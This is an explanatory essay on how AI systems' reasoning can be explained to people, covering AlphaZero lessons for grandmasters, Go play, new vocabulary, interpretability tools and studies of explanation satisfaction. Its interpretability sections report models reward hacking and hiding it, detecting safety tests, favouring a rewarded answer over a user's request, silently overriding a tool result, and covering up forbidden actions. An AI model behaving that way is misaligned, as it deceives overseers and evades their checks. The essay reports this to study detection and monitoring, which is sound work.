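### Four grandmasters

The researchers taught the concepts to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred lines before solving new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

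| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44 percent, which would be 7 out of 16. The published version lists 15 puzzles for that player but reports a rise of 6 percentage points, so one of those two figures must be wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result.

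One puzzle shows what the players were supposed to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight's square and tempt Black into chasing the bishop away with a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That trades 9 points for 6 by the usual count, yet White comes out better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

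Players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens, but according to Schut and colleagues, combining the two in this kind of position was new. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards, and called the idea in a related puzzle "not natural".

All four players improved, but they solved so few puzzles that a slightly easier second set could account for much of the gain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but with that mix of rises and falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may be real, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

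The study also had no control group. After studying a dozen strange moves from AlphaZero, a player might start to look for strange moves in general, which would raise their score even if they hadn't grasped the particular concept. Schut and colleagues add this objection in the published version, where they call the study a proof of concept. They reply that players at this level are always looking for non-obvious ideas, so they should be harder to influence in this way.

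The researchers could have tested this by giving the grandmasters new puzzles based on concepts they had not studied. The tests with student networks did include such a comparison, and networks that had learned one concept also got better at random positions. If the grandmasters learned in a similar way, some of their improvement was also general.

### Learning an idea or copying a move

Most players who learn from chess and Go programs look up the move a program recommends. They can copy it without knowing the reason for it, and sometimes there isn't much of a reason. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings. In one run, the network gave one knight move a probability of 93 percent and one pawn move 2 percent. In another run, the figures were 6 and 89 percent. Many experts consider the two moves equally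 good, so a player who copied either version's strong preference would be copying something that arose by chance in training.

Unseen puzzles are a better test, because nobody can answer them from memory. Few studies use them, so most evidence about what players have learned comes from their games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyses professional games from 1980 to 2026. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a strong player often leaves several fights unfinished to play elsewhere. The researchers wanted to measure how much these fights depend on each other, which they call tension.

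They treated each group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a diagram. They then added a stone at random, used the Go program KataGo to estimate how this changed control of every group and area, and repeated this many times. The link between two points was strong if they were close together and control of both tended to change at once. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows when many parts of the board depend on each other.

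Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007 and began to rise in 2008. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and has stayed above its pre-2008 level. Professionals since 2016 come close to Leela Zero, a strong neural Go program.

A mixed group of Go programs played further from the previous move than professionals do, nearer the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. If they had only picked up superficial habits, their stone placement would probably have become more like the programs'. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals have learned to coordinate play across the whole board.

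This is suggestive, but a player could also reach a tense position just by memorizing a program's opening. The rise also began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were much weaker. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early progress in computer Go, but there was no comparison group, so other changes in how professionals train could be responsible. They also found that human players still make more mistakes as fights build up, while the programs' error rates stay low. So professionals now enter more complicated positions, but haven't learned to handle them as well as the programs do.

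Earlier studies that Cerioli and colleagues cite also give mixed evidence on whether players learn from AI or copy it. Some link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, which suggests learning. Another found that players were converging on fewer patterns, as they would if they were copying.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues deliberately gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions for the concepts, partly because their method doesn't produce any. They describe one concept as roughly about manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. In the published version, they add that a truly new concept may need a new term.

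Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing new words for concepts that machines have learned. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. Even a direction in a network that seems to match a human concept will probably differ from it in some cases. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the familiar name encourages people to assume that it means what they mean by sentiment, and that a new word would remind them to check.

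A good new word also has to be at the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to be used again, while a word like "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost no information. Hewitt and colleagues compare the first extreme to tracing every calculation in a network, and the second to looking only at its outputs. Useful words, such as "doomscroll" or chess players' "fork" and "pin", are in between. This is Horacek's granularity requirement applied to a single word instead of a whole explanation.

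They also require that a concept lie just beyond what people can work out alone but within reach if someone helps them, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. This is also why they chose world champions as students. Hewitt and colleagues write that the champions successfully learned AlphaZero's concepts. That is a much stronger claim than the AlphaZero paper's own "proof of concept", even though Been Kim is an author of both papers.

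In their own experiments, the researchers taught a language model new words. The model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for each new word and adjusted only those numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of answers and another made them more varied. A third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer, so that people could study the results and learn what it meant. The first two words express human ideas to a machine, so only the third goes in the direction that matters for explanations, from machine to people.

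*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to have a model explain a word it has learned. The researchers trained a new word to make Gemma, a small language model from Google, answer in a single sentence. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word. One suggestion was "lack", which seemed to have little to do with short answers, but using it in place of the new word also affected Gemma's answers. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym, a word that works for the model but that people wouldn't recognize as having that meaning.

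### Should people translate or learn new words?

Those who would rather translate a machine's concepts into existing words think this can work if the explanation uses enough words. People often learn about new things without new vocabulary, by combining familiar ideas. An explanation in familiar words also works for someone who will only ever read one explanation. In the experiments on what aliens eat, adding new concepts to the rules slowed people down more than any other addition.

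One of the grandmasters translated a quiet queen move by AlphaZero into terms any club player could follow. The grandmaster explained that the move kept an enemy knight out, protected a pawn, and put the queen on a better square for a later pawn advance.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description in existing words may always be possible, but object that it can be too long to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house" would find it hard to talk about houses, and would never form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". The grandmaster's explanation also covers only one move. A player can't learn from it what the queen move has in common with the bishop's detour, although the same concept vector connects them. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what the connection is either.

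Two other arguments against new words are weaker. One is that larger models will come to share human concepts, so new words won't be needed. That may have seemed likely while machines were catching up with people, but a machine that plays better than any person must be doing something people don't yet do. The other is that a complete map of a network's parts would explain it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't properly understand how it works.

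Giving one of AlphaZero's concepts a new name could make players feel they understood it when they had only learned what to call it, as with the invented terms in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. Translation can fail in a similar way, because an ordinary English word such as "lack" can affect a model in a way that people could not predict from its dictionary definition.

A new word is therefore worth learning mainly for people who will use it often. If the lender named the first number in its network, a loan officer might learn from example files what a high or low value looks like, and find the name useful when discussing difficult cases. An applicant who receives only one letter from the lender would have little use for the name.

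An experiment could compare the two approaches by having two groups of strong players study the same AlphaZero puzzles, one with a new name for each concept and the other with a description in ordinary chess terms. A third group would study puzzles based on other concepts, to show how much of any improvement comes from getting used to AlphaZero's style. All three groups would then solve new puzzles, including some where the concept doesn't apply and the natural move is best, because a player who had only learned to look for strange moves would get those wrong.

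## How well do tools for reading language models meet the three requirements?

To use a probe, researchers need a concept to look for. They often don't have one when they investigate a language model, for example when it suddenly answers an English question in Russian. Over the past few years, researchers have built several kinds of tool that turn a model's activations into something people can read.

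A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. The table summarizes how well four kinds of tool meet Horacek's requirements.

| Tool | What the user gets | Focus | Vocabulary | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of labelled features | Weak, because a list doesn't answer a question | Depends on labels that someone adds later | Fixed during training, with no natural setting |
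| Attribution graph | A diagram of how one answer came about | Good for "Why this answer?" | Depends on the same kind of label | Far too fine until researchers simplify it |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about an activation | Good, but a question can prompt a false answer | Ordinary language | Follows the question, but details are often wrong |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short passages about an activation | Weak, because nobody asks it a question | Ordinary language | Too much text, and more reliable on themes than on details |

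### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe how it works:

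1. An encoder computes a strength for every feature from the activation. Most strengths come out as zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise

> (size of x − x̂)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt copy, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features.

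Nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Researchers can test a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from OpenAI researchers that a label can pass this test by describing something merely correlated with what the feature does. For example, a feature labelled "apologies" might track customer service emails.

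The result is a list of the features in the activation at one point in a text. Someone who asks why the model gave a certain answer would have to work out which of them, if any, affected that answer.

### How many features should there be?

A larger dictionary gives a more detailed list. In one early example, a feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary replaced that feature with three, one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encoded ordinary text.

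Besides splitting features in this way, larger dictionaries can contain information that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues found this by comparing two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They copied features one at a time from the larger dictionary (1,536 features) into the smaller (768). Some features made the rebuilt activations more accurate, so they held information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made them less accurate, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then counted twice. People who choose a coarse description over a fine one may therefore lose some information altogether, and they can't tell from the list of features what is missing.

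Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but rebuilding a blue square then takes two of them. If the penalty is λ for each active feature, the total is 2λ. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only its "blue square" feature, so the penalty is λ. Training therefore favours the combinations, although they add no information.

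Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. The second autoencoder split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to reveal a network's natural units, a single complete list of features that don't break down any further. Many researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would do this. The paper leaves open whether such a list exists, and it recommends trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

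Horacek holds that the right level of detail depends on the request. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether a model connects a question with science needs a "scientist" feature, while one who suspects that the model confuses Einstein with Niels Bohr needs a more specific feature. But a sparse autoencoder's level of detail is fixed before anyone asks a question. The number of features on a list is also a poor measure of its length, since "blue square" can be one feature or two.

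Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need a dictionary at all. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons (individual numbers in an activation) often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of this on flaws in the design of early networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model made sense to people, but with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of them are easy to interpret.

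According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), Goodfire could remove the weakest 92 percent of a language model's neuron activations while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it is right, a network has its own units, but they could still be too small for the question a person wants to ask.

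### Tracing a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to one answer. In an example that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin".

The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", this swap should have made little difference. The graph gives a line of reasoning, Horacek's first kind of explanation, and the swap shows that the middle step mattered.

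A full graph has too many features and links for anyone to follow, so researchers simplify it. They prune features and links that contributed little to the answer, and group features with similar roles, such as several that respond to Texas, into one.

The invented lender's small network is simple enough to show both. Its first layer computes two numbers, A and B, from the applicant's income, debt ratio and years in her job, and its last layer computes 4A − 5B. The table shows how many points each of these three inputs contributed through A and through B.

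| | Through A | Through B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +60 | +15 | +75 |
| Debt ratio | −40 | −75 | −115 |
| Years in job | +20 | +50 | +70 |
| Total | +40 | −10 | +30 |

Grouping A and B gives the last column, which a clerk could explain to her because A and B no longer appear. Pruning is riskier because large contributions can cancel each other out, leaving small ones to decide the result. Here, removing the two weakest links, +15 and +20, leaves four links that add up to −5 instead of 30. A pruned graph should therefore come with a figure for how much of the answer it still accounts for.

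Researchers also draw the graph from a replacement model rather than from the language model itself. They train the replacement to imitate the language model's calculations using features people can inspect. Šekrst and Geld point out that the graph explains this replacement, and is true of the original only if the two work in the same way. Two models can produce the same result in different ways. The lender's formula and its network both give the applicant 30 points, but the formula subtracts 50 points for debt and the network subtracts 115. Someone who used the formula to explain the network would give the wrong reasons for the correct score.

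The Dallas experiment partly deals with this objection, because the original model itself answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat such interventions as the best available standard for checking an explanation. However, each graph takes specialists a great deal of work, while people use a commercial model billions of times a day.

### Asking a question about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions such as "What language is this text in?" about another model's activation. Researchers insert the activation into the oracle's input where a word would normally go, and train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answers. In one training example, a user had told a model to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The oracle received an activation from later in the conversation, along with a question about how the assistant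 was engaging the user. The correct answer was that the assistant was presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

Of the four tools, oracles come closest to Horacek's idea of focus, since the user can ask for exactly what they want to know. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found two problems with oracles they had trained:

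- Scores shifted by about 10 percent in either direction when the researchers reworded a question. One test asked either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern.
- The oracles made things up with confidence. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

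They add that their simple training method, which used a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

An oracle can also guess an answer from the question alone. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. In van Fraassen's theory, a question that presupposes something false should be corrected, but an oracle isn't trained to do this if all its training questions have straightforward answers.

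"Why" questions are also difficult for these tools. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a tool that answers questions about activations from several families of language models, using a decoder that can be a different model from the one under study. The paper describes the tool's output as a readout of the information someone can recover from an activation, and warns against treating it as a causal explanation. Such a tool may therefore answer "Why did the model refuse?" with something that was present in the activation but didn't influence the refusal.

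### Turning an activation into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in English without needing a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, this tool compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a text. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

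> loss = average of (size of h − h′)²

where h is the original activation and h′ the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by correcting its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately.

The loss doesn't require the verbalizer to write readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early versions produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. So they first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read many pieces of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries.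 During the joint training that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

> 1 − loss / average of (size of h − h̄)²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Summaries of what the model had read therefore got about half as far as the finished tool.

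To test whether the texts say anything about what the model will do, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the line break between them already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers then tried to change the plan:

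1. They edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited text into activations.
3. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break.

This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

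The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer's text might carry information in a private code, for example in the order of its passages. They shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the rebuilt activations became only slightly less accurate. Most of the useful information therefore seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, which helps meet the vocabulary requirement. However, the writing got worse during training because nothing rewarded clear prose.

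### Themes and invented details

The verbalizer's texts often contain false statements. One text about the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the verbalizer's claims against the original texts. Claims about a general theme were right more often than claims about a name or a quotation, and even false claims were usually related to the text's subject. Claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

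Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for a general audience, describes how the company's researchers deal with this by reading the texts for themes instead of relying on single claims, and by trying to confirm their findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

They followed this practice when a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong answer. A user had set the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to run some code, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph confirmed this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The researchers used the verbalizer's texts to decide where to look, and the graph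 to explain why the model gave 491 rather than 492.

### Does the text explain the activation or only identify it?

Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine a verbalizer writing that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the score may not change even if the second claim, which is the explanation, is false.

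They make the same point with the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If the reconstructor recovered Texas equally well from either phrase, both would score the same, but only the first shows a reader how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Similarly, the lender could use a file number to find everything it has on the refused applicant, but the number wouldn't help her understand why it refused her.

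The evidence that the texts identify something real is fairly strong. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. In parts of the conversation where the wording was identical for all three words, the verbalizers named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and one of the other words at 2.8 percent at most. The verbalizers could not have guessed the word from the conversation, so they must have got it from the activations.

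The rabbit experiment goes further, because changing the text changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the model's behaviour, but they don't think it establishes what role the activation plays. In a similar experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the text had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change might have acted like a new instruction, whether or not the original activation resembled a belief.

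The disagreement matters most for safety tests, where a model may behave well because it has detected the test. Anthropic reports that verbalizers' texts showed signs that the model had detected a test on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. In a test of whether the model would do damage while writing code, the figure was 16 percent, although the model never mentioned being tested. The signs became less common, or no more common, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results.

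Their objection is convincing as a criticism of the reconstruction score, but less so as a criticism of the developers, who don't treat a good score as proof. But nobody can look up what a model believes, so the other methods are weakest where investigators most need them. Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the parts of a text that identify an activation from those that describe what it does, and marking the descriptions as hypotheses until they are tested. They suggest testing a claim by editing it, as with the rabbit, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

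### Do the texts answer an investigator's question?

An investigator who applies a natural language autoencoder to every token gets hundreds of words per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for conversations of more than about ten thousand tokens. Most of the text may also be unrelated to what the investigator is looking for. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations for conversations that contained a known threat, such as a hidden instruction planted to hijack the model. In three of the four collections of conversations, another language model judged that only 1.3 to 30 percent of the explanations were about the threat.

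Choosing which tokens to explain helps a great deal. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple program to pick promising tokens based on the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. On three of the collections, explaining 5 percent of the tokens kept about 96 percent of the success rate, where success meant getting an explanation about the threat. The program was trained on explanations already judged for relevance to the same kind of threat, so an investigator with a new question would need new examples.

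Investigators don't always know what to ask, though, and Horacek's focus requirement assumes that the recipient of an explanation does. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, the verbalizer's texts referred to Russian long before the reply. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle a question that led to the same discovery.

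An experiment with a known right answer gives a better idea of how useful the tool is. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this. One supposed flaw was that reward models scored recipes higher if they included chocolate. An AI agent then tried to discover the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent with other tools.

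The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly stood for flaws in reward models. Its features were too detailed for an investigator who wanted the common cause. The natural language autoencoder sometimes named that cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. Its output also depended on which layer of the model it read. A version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual flaws but never the general idea. Only texts from a layer just before the middle mentioned that.

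Even with the best tool, the agent failed at least 85 percent of the time. The researchers had also planted the hidden motive themselves, so they knew when the agent was right. With an ordinary model, an investigator would have to decide whether to believe the text.

### Can the tools make fewer false statements?

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce invented claims by separating the task of reading the model from that of answering questions. Their tool first tries to rebuild the text the model was processing, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the information was already missing from the rebuilt text.

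They also used preference training, in which the tool produced several versions of each text and learned to prefer those that preserved the main point, the details, and the names and numbers. In one test, they took activations from a language model that had read 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. They compared the tool with three tools that answer questions directly, including an activation oracle.

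| Method | Invented a name | Right name | Right sex | Age within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions directly | 87–99% | 1–9% | 99–100% | 32–39% |
| Rebuilding the text first | 6% | 0% | 96% | 49% |
| The same, with preference training | 10% | 3% | 70% | 27% |
| Guessing without the activation | 0% | 0% | 70% | 20% |

Rebuilding the text nearly eliminated invented names, but mostly because the tool left names out. This is still a big improvement for an investigator, because a missing name doesn't mislead anyone. Leaving names out also fits Horacek's preference for giving partial information when a proper answer isn't available.

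Preference training made the tool better at conveying the general point. On a set of harmful requests, the trained tool recovered the user's intent 77 percent of the time, compared with 54 to 66 percent for the tools that answer directly. But its answers about a patient's sex became no better than guesses, and the rebuilt texts became more repetitive.

Zhao and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and their method addresses only false statements about what a model has read. Even a perfectly rebuilt text would show what information reached the model, but not what the model did with it.

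### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. For years, the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs belong to that programme. The team now focuses on work it expects to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

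One reason Lindsey gives is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also notes that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

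According to Lindsey, the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

Šekrst and Geld's distinction matters less for a monitor than for an investigation. A monitor that turned activations into text could be useful even if the text only identified a suspicious activation, because someone could then look closer. But when a company tells the public why its model attacked somebody's computer, the explanation has to be true.

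## Is an explanation that people find clear also true and useful?

An explanation can satisfy the person who receives it, help them understand or decide something, and faithfully describe what produced the result, but it can also do any one of these without the others. The lender's false letter about a minimum income of 35,000 would probably satisfy the refused applicant, and could even get her a loan if she earned more. A printout of the first layer of the lender's network would be faithful, but it wouldn't satisfy her and she couldn't use it.

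Satisfaction is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers only have to ask people. Evaluations of AI explanations often rely heavily on satisfaction surveys, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025).

### Do empty reasons work?

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from an experiment at the City University of New York, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others one that told them nothing ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more. The table gives the share of people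 who agreed.

| Reason | Small favour | Large favour | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% | 37.5% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% | 50% |
| Real | 94% | 42% | 62.5% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours and made no difference for large ones. Popular accounts tend to leave out the result for large favours. The statistician Andrew Gelman criticises this omission in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) and adds that the study is too small to prove much. Across all participants, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11 points. The 33-point rise for small favours comes from comparing two groups of 15 people.

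*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication with somewhat different wording, did not reproduce the result. It also found that the content of a reason mattered even at a photocopier, since fewer people agreed when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick. Langer and her co-authors replied, according to Gelman, that they had only claimed people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

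Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". People's trust in the app was similar with empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than with none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group that got explanations, real or empty, chose it, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

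With ten people in each group, this only suggests an effect, and another experiment points the other way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

People may give up a place at a photocopier or pick a salad just to be polite or avoid an argument, so these choices are also a poor measure of their satisfaction with an explanation. Evidence about satisfaction has to come from studies that measure it, preferably along with learning.

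### Does satisfaction show that people have learned?

Shymanski and colleagues measured both. They asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which someone should start claiming a Social Security pension to get the most money from it, a task few people know how to do. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and a third got none. All three groups then worked on ten new cases without help, for a bonus that shrank with each year their answer was from the best one.

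People who read the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who read the empty ones (p = 0.0025), and earned larger bonuses than those who read empty explanations or none. Yet people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in errors and earnings. The useful explanations did not clearly reduce errors compared with no explanation (p = 0.073), probably because seeing the right answers during practice already helped somewhat.

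Those explanations were deliberately good or bad. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, asked whether people learn more from ordinary explanations that they find more satisfying. In one of their five studies, 396 people each read a textbook answer to a question such as why the angle of the sun affects the seasons. They rated how satisfying the answer was and how much they had learned, then took a four-question test. People who thought they had learned more were more satisfied, but neither rating had a detectable relation to test scores.

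A four-question test is crude, and some people may have already known the answers. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore asked another 320 people to write down explanations from memory and answer test questions. The test scores again had no clear relation to satisfaction. Across all their studies, the researchers found only weak evidence that people are more satisfied when they have actually learned more.

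They also found that people are satisfied with an explanation partly because they feel they have learned something. This fits the experiments with jargon, where technical words made circular explanations more satisfying by seeming to fill a gap. Satisfaction may still be useful, because people who were more satisfied with an explanation were more curious about related questions and no less curious about the original one. A satisfying letter might therefore encourage the applicant to find out more, but the lender can't treat her satisfaction as a sign that she has understood it.

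### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An explanation of AI advice should help people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured these two abilities separately. In one experiment, 80 students each answered ten questions from the admission test for American law schools, with ChatGPT-5's answer beside each question. The researchers chose questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. Some students saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the model assigned to each option.

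| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
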